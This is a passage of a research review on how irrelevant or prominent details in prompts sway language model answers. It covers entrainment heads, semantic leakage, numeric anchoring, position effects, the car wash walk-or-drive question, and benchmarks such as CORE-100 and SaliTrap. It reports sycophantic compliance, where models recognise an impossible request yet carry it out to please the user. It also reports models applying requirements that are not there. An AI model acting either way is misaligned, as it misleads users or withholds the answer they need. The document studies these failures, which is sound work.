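Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Two papers from 2026 qualify this conclusion. In one, Liu and Chu searched for heads separately for each of 16 types of fact and kept those that at least half of the searches selected. These shared heads made up 2 to 4% of each model. Switching them off reduced the average rise in log-probability from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect.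 The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Distraction had lowered average accuracy in this test from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for attention heads on each of 19 types of relation and on a mixture of all of them, keeping 80 heads from each search. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. On average, a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with the 6 expected by chance. Heads selected for one relation still worked best on that relation, so the heads are partly general and partly specific. The mixed set also did less harm to ordinary answers, perhaps because a search on one relation picks up heads that the model needs to recall that kind of fact.

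Zheng and Shi counted only the roughly three quarters of prompts in which the distraction had noticeably weakened the right answer. Both papers tested removing attention heads on models with no more than nine billion parameters.

### The difference from induction heads

Induction heads also copy from the prompt, but they need a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The induction head can then find a token that followed an earlier A and copy it. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with the meaningless sequence "Category 40 ids node struction". When its first four words appear again, the model predicts "struction".

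Entrainment doesn't require this repetition. Putting the word "Asia" before the question about Greece is enough, even though nothing in the question repeats the text that came before "Asia". But the two processes can operate together. In Zheng and Shi's prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the word "is" comes before both "Tokyo" and the answer the model must produce, so induction heads could also promote "Tokyo". Random words are therefore better evidence that entrainment is a separate effect.

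### Larger models resist some distractions better than others

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, a family from 2023 with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They described the rise in the distracting token's logit, E, by a power law:

E(N) = a · N^b

The rise was roughly proportional to N^b, where N is the number of parameters. For false statements that contradict the right answer, b was −0.33, so each doubling of model size reduced the rise by about 20%. For random words, b was +0.22, so each doubling increased it by about 16%. From the smallest model to the largest, the rise fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements but grew from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. In Pythia, a second family of models, the rise also shrank with size for false statements and grew for random words.

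The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at rejecting statements that conflict with their knowledge. A random word makes no claim for the model to reject, so only the tendency to repeat affects the answer.

Liu and Chu's results on newer models agree in part. Larger models were less prone to repeat a true sentence from the prompt, but slightly more prone to repeat a false one. The prompt's influence on sentences that did *not* appear in it also grew with model size. In Qwen3 models, an opinion in the prompt raised the average log-probability of a supportive answer to another question by 0.06 at 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.27 at 32 billion. Larger models apparently copy less word for word and pick up more of the prompt's topic or style.

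### Semantic leakage

The prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" led GPT-4o to answer "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. The word "yellow" makes an answer that people associate with yellow more likely. Similarly, a prompt saying that a man likes koalas led to the answer that he eats eucalyptus leaves. Leakage can even come from a meaning that a word does not have in the prompt. When a prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed home the next day because she got hurt, GPT-4o gave "ankle" as the injured part.

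Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each paired with a version that lacks the irrelevant word. A program converted the word and the two replies to vectors and measured how close each reply was to the word in meaning. A pair scored 1 if the reply to the full prompt was closer, 0 if the other reply was closer and 0.5 if they were equally close. The leak rate is the average score, which would be 50% for a model without leakage. All 13 models had higher rates, from 61 to 86% depending on the model and the method of comparing meanings. Most instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their pretrained versions, whereas in Liu and Chu's tests instruction tuning made models less prone to distraction by true statements.

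The leak rate measures how often a reply moves toward the word, not how far. Many of the prompts also have no correct answer. For example, a man who likes yellow may well drive a school bus. One could object that the model is building a plausible character from the few details it has.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this objection by giving the detail to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. They also found social stereotyping. When "someone" walked past a shop or another place associated with women, 34.8% of replies called the person female, compared with 14.2% when the person was walking down the street. Measured by token probabilities, passing such a place had 81% of the effect of taking part in the activity there.

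This makes it unlikely that the models are only inferring what one person is like. Another possible explanation is that neighboring sentences in ordinary writing are usually related, so a model trained to continue text may have learned to connect them. For example, a writer who mentions koalas just before Michael's favorite food may be setting up a joke about eucalyptus, but a user who wants a factual answer does not want the model to invent a connection.

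Telling a model to avoid a concept doesn't fully keep it from leaking into the answer. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the models almost always avoided the forbidden words, but their replies were still closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that never mentioned it. Larger models may be more prone to leakage in general, according to a 2025 analysis by Smilga described in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026).

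### Numbers that pull an estimate

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Language models are subject to it too. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models in two ways. One test asked whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, then asked for the number itself. The other put an unrelated sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question about the weight of a pelican.

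For the higher-or-lower questions, they used a high and a low anchor and computed an anchoring index:

index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 2,500 and 500 lead to median answers of 1,800 and 1,000, the index is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the difference between the answers was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For the slot machine questions, the answer had to change significantly and by more than 20% on average.

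| Model | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Slot machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The two columns need different interpretations. A person who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords probably has some reason for choosing that number, so a model that knows little about fjords may sensibly take it as a hint. A number from a slot machine gives no such hint, but that test measures only the size of the change, so an answer that moves away from 114 counts as much as one that moves toward it. Some of the smallest model's 61.1% could therefore reflect general instability.

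Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a stricter design. They gave the models 100 questions, each with nine numerical answers to choose from, and compared the slot machine sentence with the same sentence with the number replaced by a string of X's. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a low anchor lowered the expected answer by 14% of the range of options and a high anchor raised it by 20%. If the options run from 15 to 49 days, 20% is about seven days. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only 6% and 2%, also toward the anchor. Entrainment of the number alone cannot explain this, because the models answered with a letter and had to connect the anchor with the option that contained it.

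The researchers also traced how the anchor affects the answer inside the model. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt, then combined some internal connections from the run with X's with the rest from the run with the number, and measured how much of the anchor's effect disappeared. Swapping connections between components removed the effect more efficiently than swapping whole components. Low and high anchors used largely the same connections, so the effect appears to depend on common pathways for numbers in the prompt rather than on a single faulty part.

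Recent commercial models differ widely in how closely they follow a number in the prompt. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models had to count errors, and some prompts supplied a count. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed that count closely, even when it was wrong, while two Gemini models kept undercounting with or without it. The supplied count was a claim about the task, so the study did not test the effect of irrelevant numbers.

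Researchers also disagree on whether stronger models are less prone to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) contrasts Huang and colleagues' results with those of Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Jhang presents the same number in two ways, as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A model that doesn't know the answer should use the number when it comes from the reliable source and ignore it when it is random, so the difference between the two effects is more informative than either alone.

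Some of the disagreement may come from how the tests are designed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this by combining nine models with different questions, anchor distances, instructions and rules for handling extreme answers, which gives 2,430 ways to test for anchoring. A researcher who reports only one of these tests could reach a conclusion that another test would not support.

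### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

Suppose a math problem says that Maria buys four boxes of six pencils and that her brother is 12 years old, then asks how many pencils she bought. The answer is 24, and the brother's age is irrelevant. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant details like this to grade-school math problems. According to Liu and Chu, a single added clause substantially reduced the accuracy of models that otherwise solved the problems reliably.

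Entrainment may contribute to such errors by making "12" more probable when the model writes out its calculation. Training examples may also contribute, because school exercises rarely contain a number that the solution does not use, so a model can learn to put every number into the calculation. If it adds 12 to 24, its answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The 2023 results come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

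### Position and order

A detail's influence also depends on its position in the prompt. One reason is causal masking, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Earlier tokens can therefore pass information to more positions, and this effect accumulates over layers. Suppose a text has ten tokens and every attention step weights all the tokens it can use equally. The following table shows how much each of three tokens contributes to the result at the last position.

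| Attention layers | 1st token | 5th token | 10th token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 51% | 4% | 0.1% |

After one layer, all ten tokens contribute equally. The second layer combines vectors that already contain a share of the first token, so that token is counted repeatedly. Real models do not weight tokens equally. Each layer also carries a token's own vector forward, which keeps the last tokens from fading as they do in this example.

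Position encoding can favor the end of the prompt. Without it, attention weights would not depend directly on how far apart two tokens are. Llama and many other models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their product depends on the distance between them. If a query and a key are otherwise identical, their product is largest at distance zero. This gives nearby text an advantage, so more distant text needs to be a better match to get the same attention weight.

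One tendency favors the beginning of the prompt and the other favors the end, so information in the middle is at a disadvantage. This fits the best-known result on long prompts. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models of the time used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle. Training can strengthen or offset these tendencies, so the pattern may vary between models.

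The order of the options also matters in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and picks option A for the other 40. It scores 100% if A is right for all 40, 60% if A is right for none of them, and 70% if the right answers to those 40 are spread evenly over four options. When Owusu and colleagues measured anchoring, they presented each question in 20 random orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for a letter or position would not look like an effect of the anchor.

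In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested how the order of search results affects current models' answers. They invented small collections of documents with fictional names, so that the models could not answer from memory. Each model searched a collection and received a page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They then swapped the positions of the correct and misleading documents. In a separate test, they put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt and changed which document came first. The table gives the increase in wrong answers, in percentage points, when the misleading document came first.

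| Model | Model searches | Full text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 |

When all the text was in the prompt, the order of the evidence had a detectable effect in only one of the ten models. However, the prompts were short, with five pieces of evidence that were usually under 20 words each, so the result does not rule out position effects in long documents.

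During a search, the order of documents can affect both which ones a model reads and how it weighs them. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

Relying on order in this way can be reasonable. A real search engine usually puts better results first, and the models had only three actions for searching and opening documents, so they could not check much further. It leads to systematic errors when the ranking is unrelated to reliability, as in this experiment, or when someone has manipulated it.

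Xiao and Yu also separated the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content. They gave nine models a record of ten earlier search steps and observed whether the models moved on to a more productive line of search. A neutral record made no difference to eight of them. A record of equal length that followed a dead end reduced the likelihood of changing direction by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. In these short searches, the content of the earlier steps mattered more than their length.

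## Prominent details that override unstated conditions

A distance of 50 meters is a good reason to walk to a coffee shop, but not to a car wash, only because of an unstated condition, a requirement the user does not mention but the answer must meet. In this case, the car has to be at the car wash. A number from a slot machine has no bearing on a pelican's weight, but the right answer to most questions about walking or driving depends on distance, so a model cannot avoid such errors by ignoring distances.

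### The car wash question

The question comes from a post on the social network Mastodon by a user who had put it to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. A few days later, Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated it through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 chose "drive" on the first attempt. Over ten further attempts, five models chose it every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. For those 33, "walk" was a systematic error. For the 15 with mixed results, sampling determined which of the two competing answers they gave. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, chose "drive" seven times out of ten.

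Perplexity's Sonar was one of the models whose first answer was correct, but its reasoning had nothing to do with needing the car. It argued that driving 50 meters is cleaner than walking because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten later attempts but concluded "walk" each time. A score that counts only correct choices would give the first answer full credit.

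Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. The comparison is loose because each person answered only once. The survey figure is the share of people who thought of the car, while a score of seven out of ten means that the same model answered correctly on some attempts and not on others.

Jo sorted the wrong replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by their reasoning. About 70% treated the question as one about distance alone. Another 20% or so added reasons for walking, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival, as if it would already be there. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model corrected itself in 95% of the conversations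 that began without special instructions. The follow-up question reveals the problem, but the corrections suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge.

### How the answer changes with distance

A model might say "walk" because the need for the car has no effect on its answer, or because the effect is too small. Li and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by varying the distance. They used the seven models with public parameters mentioned earlier, known as open-weight models, and took the log-odds of walking as a decision score:

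s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score was computed at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, first for a trip to the car wash and then for a trip to a coffee shop. A positive score favors walking. Driving is always right for the car wash because the car has to be there. For coffee, walking is right when the shop is near and driving is right when it is far. If the need for the car determined the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

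In six of the seven models it did not. The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve in all seven, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, and lay below it by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the shift, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which the model favors driving to the car wash |
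|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B favors walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away by about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, the odds are about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip cuts the odds by a factor of 33, but walking remains the overwhelming favorite. The model switches to driving only when the distance makes walking unattractive, at 2 kilometers for the car wash and 5 kilometers for coffee. It treats the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which enough reasons to walk can outweigh, even though that need should rule out walking altogether.

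Whether a model answers correctly depends on its initial preference for walking as well as the size of the shift. Qwen3-4B has the largest shift of the seven models but still answers "walk", because its initial preference for walking short distances is very strong. GPT-OSS-120B answers "drive" at every distance with a shift of only 2.5, because it barely prefers walking even for coffee 10 meters away. Someone who asked only the car wash question would conclude that GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that had understood it.

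A model whose answer depends on the condition might still have a sloping curve, just as a person who knows that the car must come along would find walking 100 kilometers more absurd than walking 50 meters. GPT-OSS-120B's car wash curve fits this explanation because it slopes downward and never rises above zero. The evidence that this model's answers don't depend on the condition comes from a second errand, replacing a flat tire at a nearby shop, where its score was slightly positive at 10 meters. But this errand is a poor test, because a driver with a flat tire may sensibly walk over and ask for help. Li and colleagues' classification of conditions lists driving on a flat tire as an example of what *not* to do. The explanation doesn't fit the other six models, whose car wash curves start well above zero.

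The researchers also replaced parts of the question to compare the effects of the distance and the goal. In the six models that answered "walk", changing the distance had a larger effect than changing the goal, but how much larger depended on the replacement. With phrases that had the opposite implication, such as "buy a coffee" for the goal, the effect of distance was 8.7 to 38 times as large. With vaguer phrases, it was 1.2 to 19 times as large. The curves are better evidence because they don't depend on the choice of replacement text.

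A shift can also be large enough to produce the correct choice. In two further tests, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the required service, and how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase home. The paired curves again had correlations of 0.51 to 0.94, but most of the six models tested chose correctly at every price or distance. A model can therefore be reliable on one kind of errand and fail on another even if it combines the reasons in the same way.

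### The kinds of condition that models miss

To measure how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). In 142 of the prompts, a prominent detail such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method favors one action while an unstated condition requires another. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. They were right 84.2% of the time on these 142 prompts, but accuracy depended heavily on the kind of condition.

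| Condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means must be adequate | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tire is unfit to drive | 93.3% |
| The service must be on offer | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| The timing or procedure must fit | The store is closed | 81.7% |

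Conditions of presence were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on them ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because the word "sofa" already suggests weight, whereas the car wash question includes nothing about where the car is.

Nineteen scenarios each had three versions, with a strong, medium or weak misleading detail. For example, a car wash might be 50 meters away (strong), a ten-minute walk away (medium) or two miles away (weak). Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong detail to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one, as expected from the distance curves.

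HOB also contains 141 rewritten prompts in which the condition no longer applies. In one, the user goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is right. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9%. Perhaps some models choose the cautious option even when nothing requires it, and this is marked correct when the condition does apply. This can't be confirmed from HOB because the rewritten prompts also differ from the originals in other ways. Their lengths differ by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs the researchers examined met the standard they later adopted.

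### Scoring questions in pairs

CORE-100, their second set, meets that standard. It has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit, so that the condition applies in only one. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, which reverses the better choice. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the action. Ten models then chose between two labeled options, seven times per prompt.

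Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the action the condition calls for when the condition applies, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action when the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always chooses correctly and 0 for a model that always recommends driving, even though the second model correctly answers every question in which the car is needed.

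Selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.88 from unrounded figures). If the test had contained only questions in which the condition applies, the two models would have scored 92% and 99%, seven points apart. But GPT-5.4 also applies the condition in nearly a third of the paired questions where it is absent.

| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
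| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed present ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it ranks first on the ordinary measure, but it applied an absent one in 19 of the 100 scenarios and ranks fourth on selectivity (S). A model's average accuracy on the two versions is (1 + S) / 2. For GPT-5.4 this is about 81%, so testing only the first version overstates its performance by 11 points.

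The original failure also remains. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 when an object had to be present and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds of condition. When presence was the condition, GPT-5.4 chose the right action 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. These figures are based on 16 scenarios, so they are less precise than the overall scores.

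Selectivity measures whether the answer depends on the condition, not how useful the advice is. It treats both errors as equally bad, but in practice they often aren't. Walking to the car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip, while driving there to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel. Many users would reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which missed no conditions, to DeepSeek R1, which had slightly higher selectivity but missed 4% of them.

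The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep. They collected the models' answers in July 2026, so the results do not cover later models. A later model's success on the car wash question would be weak evidence, since the question is now famous and may appear in training data. The gift card version would help reveal a model that had merely learned to answer "drive".

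### When a model grades the answers

Researchers often have a language model grade free-form answers, but its grades can be badly wrong on paired questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers twice. Each answer named one of two options, so a simple program could read the choice and provide a reliable comparison for the model's grades.

In one round, the grader received only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and it agreed with the program in all 480 cases. In the other round, it also received a description of the scenario that both versions shared, including the original condition, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. It still graded every answer correctly when the condition applied, but when the condition was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

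The grader was given the correct answer but followed the description of the scenario instead. In an experiment that relied on such a grader, almost any model would seem to apply conditions where there are none. The researchers can easily fix this by either reading the chosen option automatically or writing separate grading instructions for each version.

### Impossible tasks full of numbers

One of the two options in the car wash question works, but Wu and colleagues tested requests in which nothing the user proposes can work. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests, each with an impossible step and figures that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a user asks for the number of trips, the total cost and the best schedule for a worker carrying 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. The sand would run out of the funnel. In another, a user plans to pay at a supermarket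 with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. A correct reply points out the problem instead of providing the calculation.

None of the 12 models reliably avoided the trap. The share of replies that did ranged from 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Depending on the model, 28.6% to 60.0% of replies carried out the whole task without objection. Requests that depended on a missing physical property, such as a funnel's inability to hold sand, were harder on average than those that broke a rule, such as paying with tokens.

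Wu and colleagues selected the items to elicit failures, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Their program had models attempt each draft item and kept natural-sounding drafts that caused an error. If a model solved a draft, the program rewrote it to make the trap harder to see. The program used four of the 12 tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for this selection, so the test is probably somewhat harder for them than for the other eight.

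The average request in the benchmark contains six numbers. When a request contained more numbers, models avoided the trap less often, and more often noticed the problem only after they had started calculating. The trend held for all four types of trap. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified model in which each number reduces the log-odds of avoiding the trap by λ, which multiplies the odds by e^(−λ). Suppose λ is 0.3 and the odds are even when a request has no numbers. Six numbers then multiply the odds by e^(−1.8), or about 0.17, and the chance of avoiding the trap falls from 50% to 14%. As in the distance experiment, the unstated condition has to outweigh the combined effect of everything that points the other way.

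However, that formula is an assumption, and the trend comes from comparing different requests. A request with ten numbers is probably also longer and more complicated than one with three, so the numbers may account for only part of the difference. Adding numbers to otherwise identical requests would be a better test.

Many replies recognized the problem early on and carried out the task regardless. Wu and colleagues call this sycophantic compliance, after sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. They summarize it in a Sycophancy Index:

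SI = compliant replies / (compliant replies + late-recognition replies)

In late-recognition replies, the model raises the problem only after starting the calculation. The index was 86.2% for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as how often the model complies after recognizing the trap. But the index overstates that rate because its denominator omits replies in which the model recognized the trap and avoided it. GLM-5.1 complied in 44.0% of all its replies and avoided the trap in 27.1%, so it complied in about 62% of these two groups combined. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives about 20%, compared with an index of 53.1%. Including late recognition would lower both results by a few percentage points. The exact effect can't be calculated because the published rates for the other outcomes add up to almost 100%, which leaves hardly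 any room for late recognition.

### Whether the model lacks the knowledge

Wu and colleagues argue that models have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. To test this, they took requests that four models had wrongly complied with and asked again in three ways. In the first version, they added a hint that the task might be impossible. In the second, they told the model that the request contained a trap and instructed it to identify the trap. In the third, they dropped the request and asked only about the underlying fact. The table shows how many of the earlier failures became correct answers.

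| Second question | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Trap revealed | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Recovery was above 90% for all four models when the question revealed the trap or asked for the fact directly. This is less impressive than it looks because the researchers retested only replies that had mentioned the problem, so the models had already shown that they knew about it. The experiment left out replies that never raised an objection, where the models might have lacked this knowledge. It also included no feasible tasks, so a model that called every task impossible would have scored 100%.

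CORE-100 provides better evidence on this point. A third version of each scenario stated the condition outright, and a fourth instead added an irrelevant remark of similar length. In one scenario, for example, the third version said that a couch was far too heavy to carry, and the fourth mentioned the color of its fabric. Compared with the irrelevant remark, stating the condition raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The irrelevant remark had almost no effect compared with the original question. So these models usually draw the right conclusion when given the missing fact, but often fail to use it when it is left unstated.

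Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open-weight models internally represent an unstated condition. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the condition applied to the prompt. The probe was right for 94.5% of prompts in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then ran each model on a prompt that stated the condition, saved the internal state at the last token, and inserted it into a run in which the condition was only implied. This raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, multiplying the odds by about 600, but changed them by −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the condition but does not use it to choose an answer.

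The experiment makes that explanation plausible for one model but doesn't prove it. A probe can succeed by picking up wording differences unrelated to the condition, and the paper's scenarios come from HOB, whose paired prompts differ in much more than the condition. These scenarios also cover a different range of combinations from the human-validated pairs in CORE-100, despite a nearly identical name. The choice of items clearly matters. GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate with and without the condition in this paper, but about 22 points less accurate without it on the validated pairs.

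### Prompts that appear to solve the problem

If models have the knowledge but fail to use it, a suitable instruction might be enough to correct them. Jo's first study seemed to confirm this. It used STAR, a method from job interview advice, which required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. The share of correct replies to the car wash question rose from 0 to 85%. Giving the model facts about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, raised it to only 30%. Combining STAR with these facts and further background information raised it to 100%.

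Jo attributes most of the effect to the task step. With STAR alone, the model described the task in terms of the car (getting the car to the car wash) in all 17 correct replies, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once a reply contains a sentence about moving the car, "drive" becomes more probable later in that reply.

The method turned out to be fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a short STAR prompt, all 100 replies were correct. Jo then placed the same STAR instructions in a prompt of more than 60 lines from a working interview-practice product. None of 20 replies was correct with one user profile, and six of 20 were correct with another.

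The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. Jo suggests that this made it state a conclusion before doing the reasoning. In a separate trial with a similar setup, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, found that the car had to be there and ended by telling the user to drive. The explanation is consistent with how models generate text, but Jo did not test it by removing only that instruction. The product's prompt also limited the length of answers and told the model to play a job candidate, and either instruction could have contributed. It is also unclear whether STAR helped produce the 100 correct replies, because the study did not ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question without it, and the newer model may need less help.

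Wu and colleagues tested three short instructions on SaliTrap with two models. The most effective instruction told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions allowed the task, and to stop if they did not. It raised the share of avoided traps from 25.9 to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4 to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The least effective instruction, which required a formal verdict of "feasible" or "infeasible" before the answer, added 18 to 19 percentage points.

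Li and colleagues found almost no benefit on CORE-100 from telling models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. They tested each instruction on four models. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative, and only one comparison showed a reliable improvement after correction for the number of tests. In that comparison, telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04.

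| Study | Test | Without remedy | With remedy | Includes cases where the condition is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, first study | Car wash question | 0% correct | 85 to 100% | No |
| Jo, second study | Car wash question, STAR alone | Not tested | 100% | No |
| Jo, second study | Car wash question, STAR inside product prompt | Not tested | 0 and 30% | No |
| Wu and colleagues | SaliTrap, two models | 13 and 26% avoided | 32 to 57% | No |
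| Li and colleagues | CORE-100, four models | Selectivity 0.61 to 0.84 | Change of −0.06 to +0.04 | Yes |

The last column may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model recommends driving in 60% of cases where the user needs the car and in 20% of cases where the user does not. An instruction to consider every requirement makes the model more cautious and adds 30 percentage points to both figures. A study that asks only the first kind of question would show accuracy rising from 60% to 90%, but selectivity stays at 0.40 because the model is no better at distinguishing the two kinds of case. Similarly, a prompt that made the model reject every request would produce a perfect score on SaliTrap.

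In one trial, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when the condition held, but it applied absent conditions 31 points more often. Selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. They kept this instruction separate from the other three because it hints at the contrast they were measuring.

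An overall score can mislead even if it covers prompts both with and without a condition. On HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. The improvement came entirely from prompts without a condition. The share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts with a condition, which the instruction was supposed to help with.

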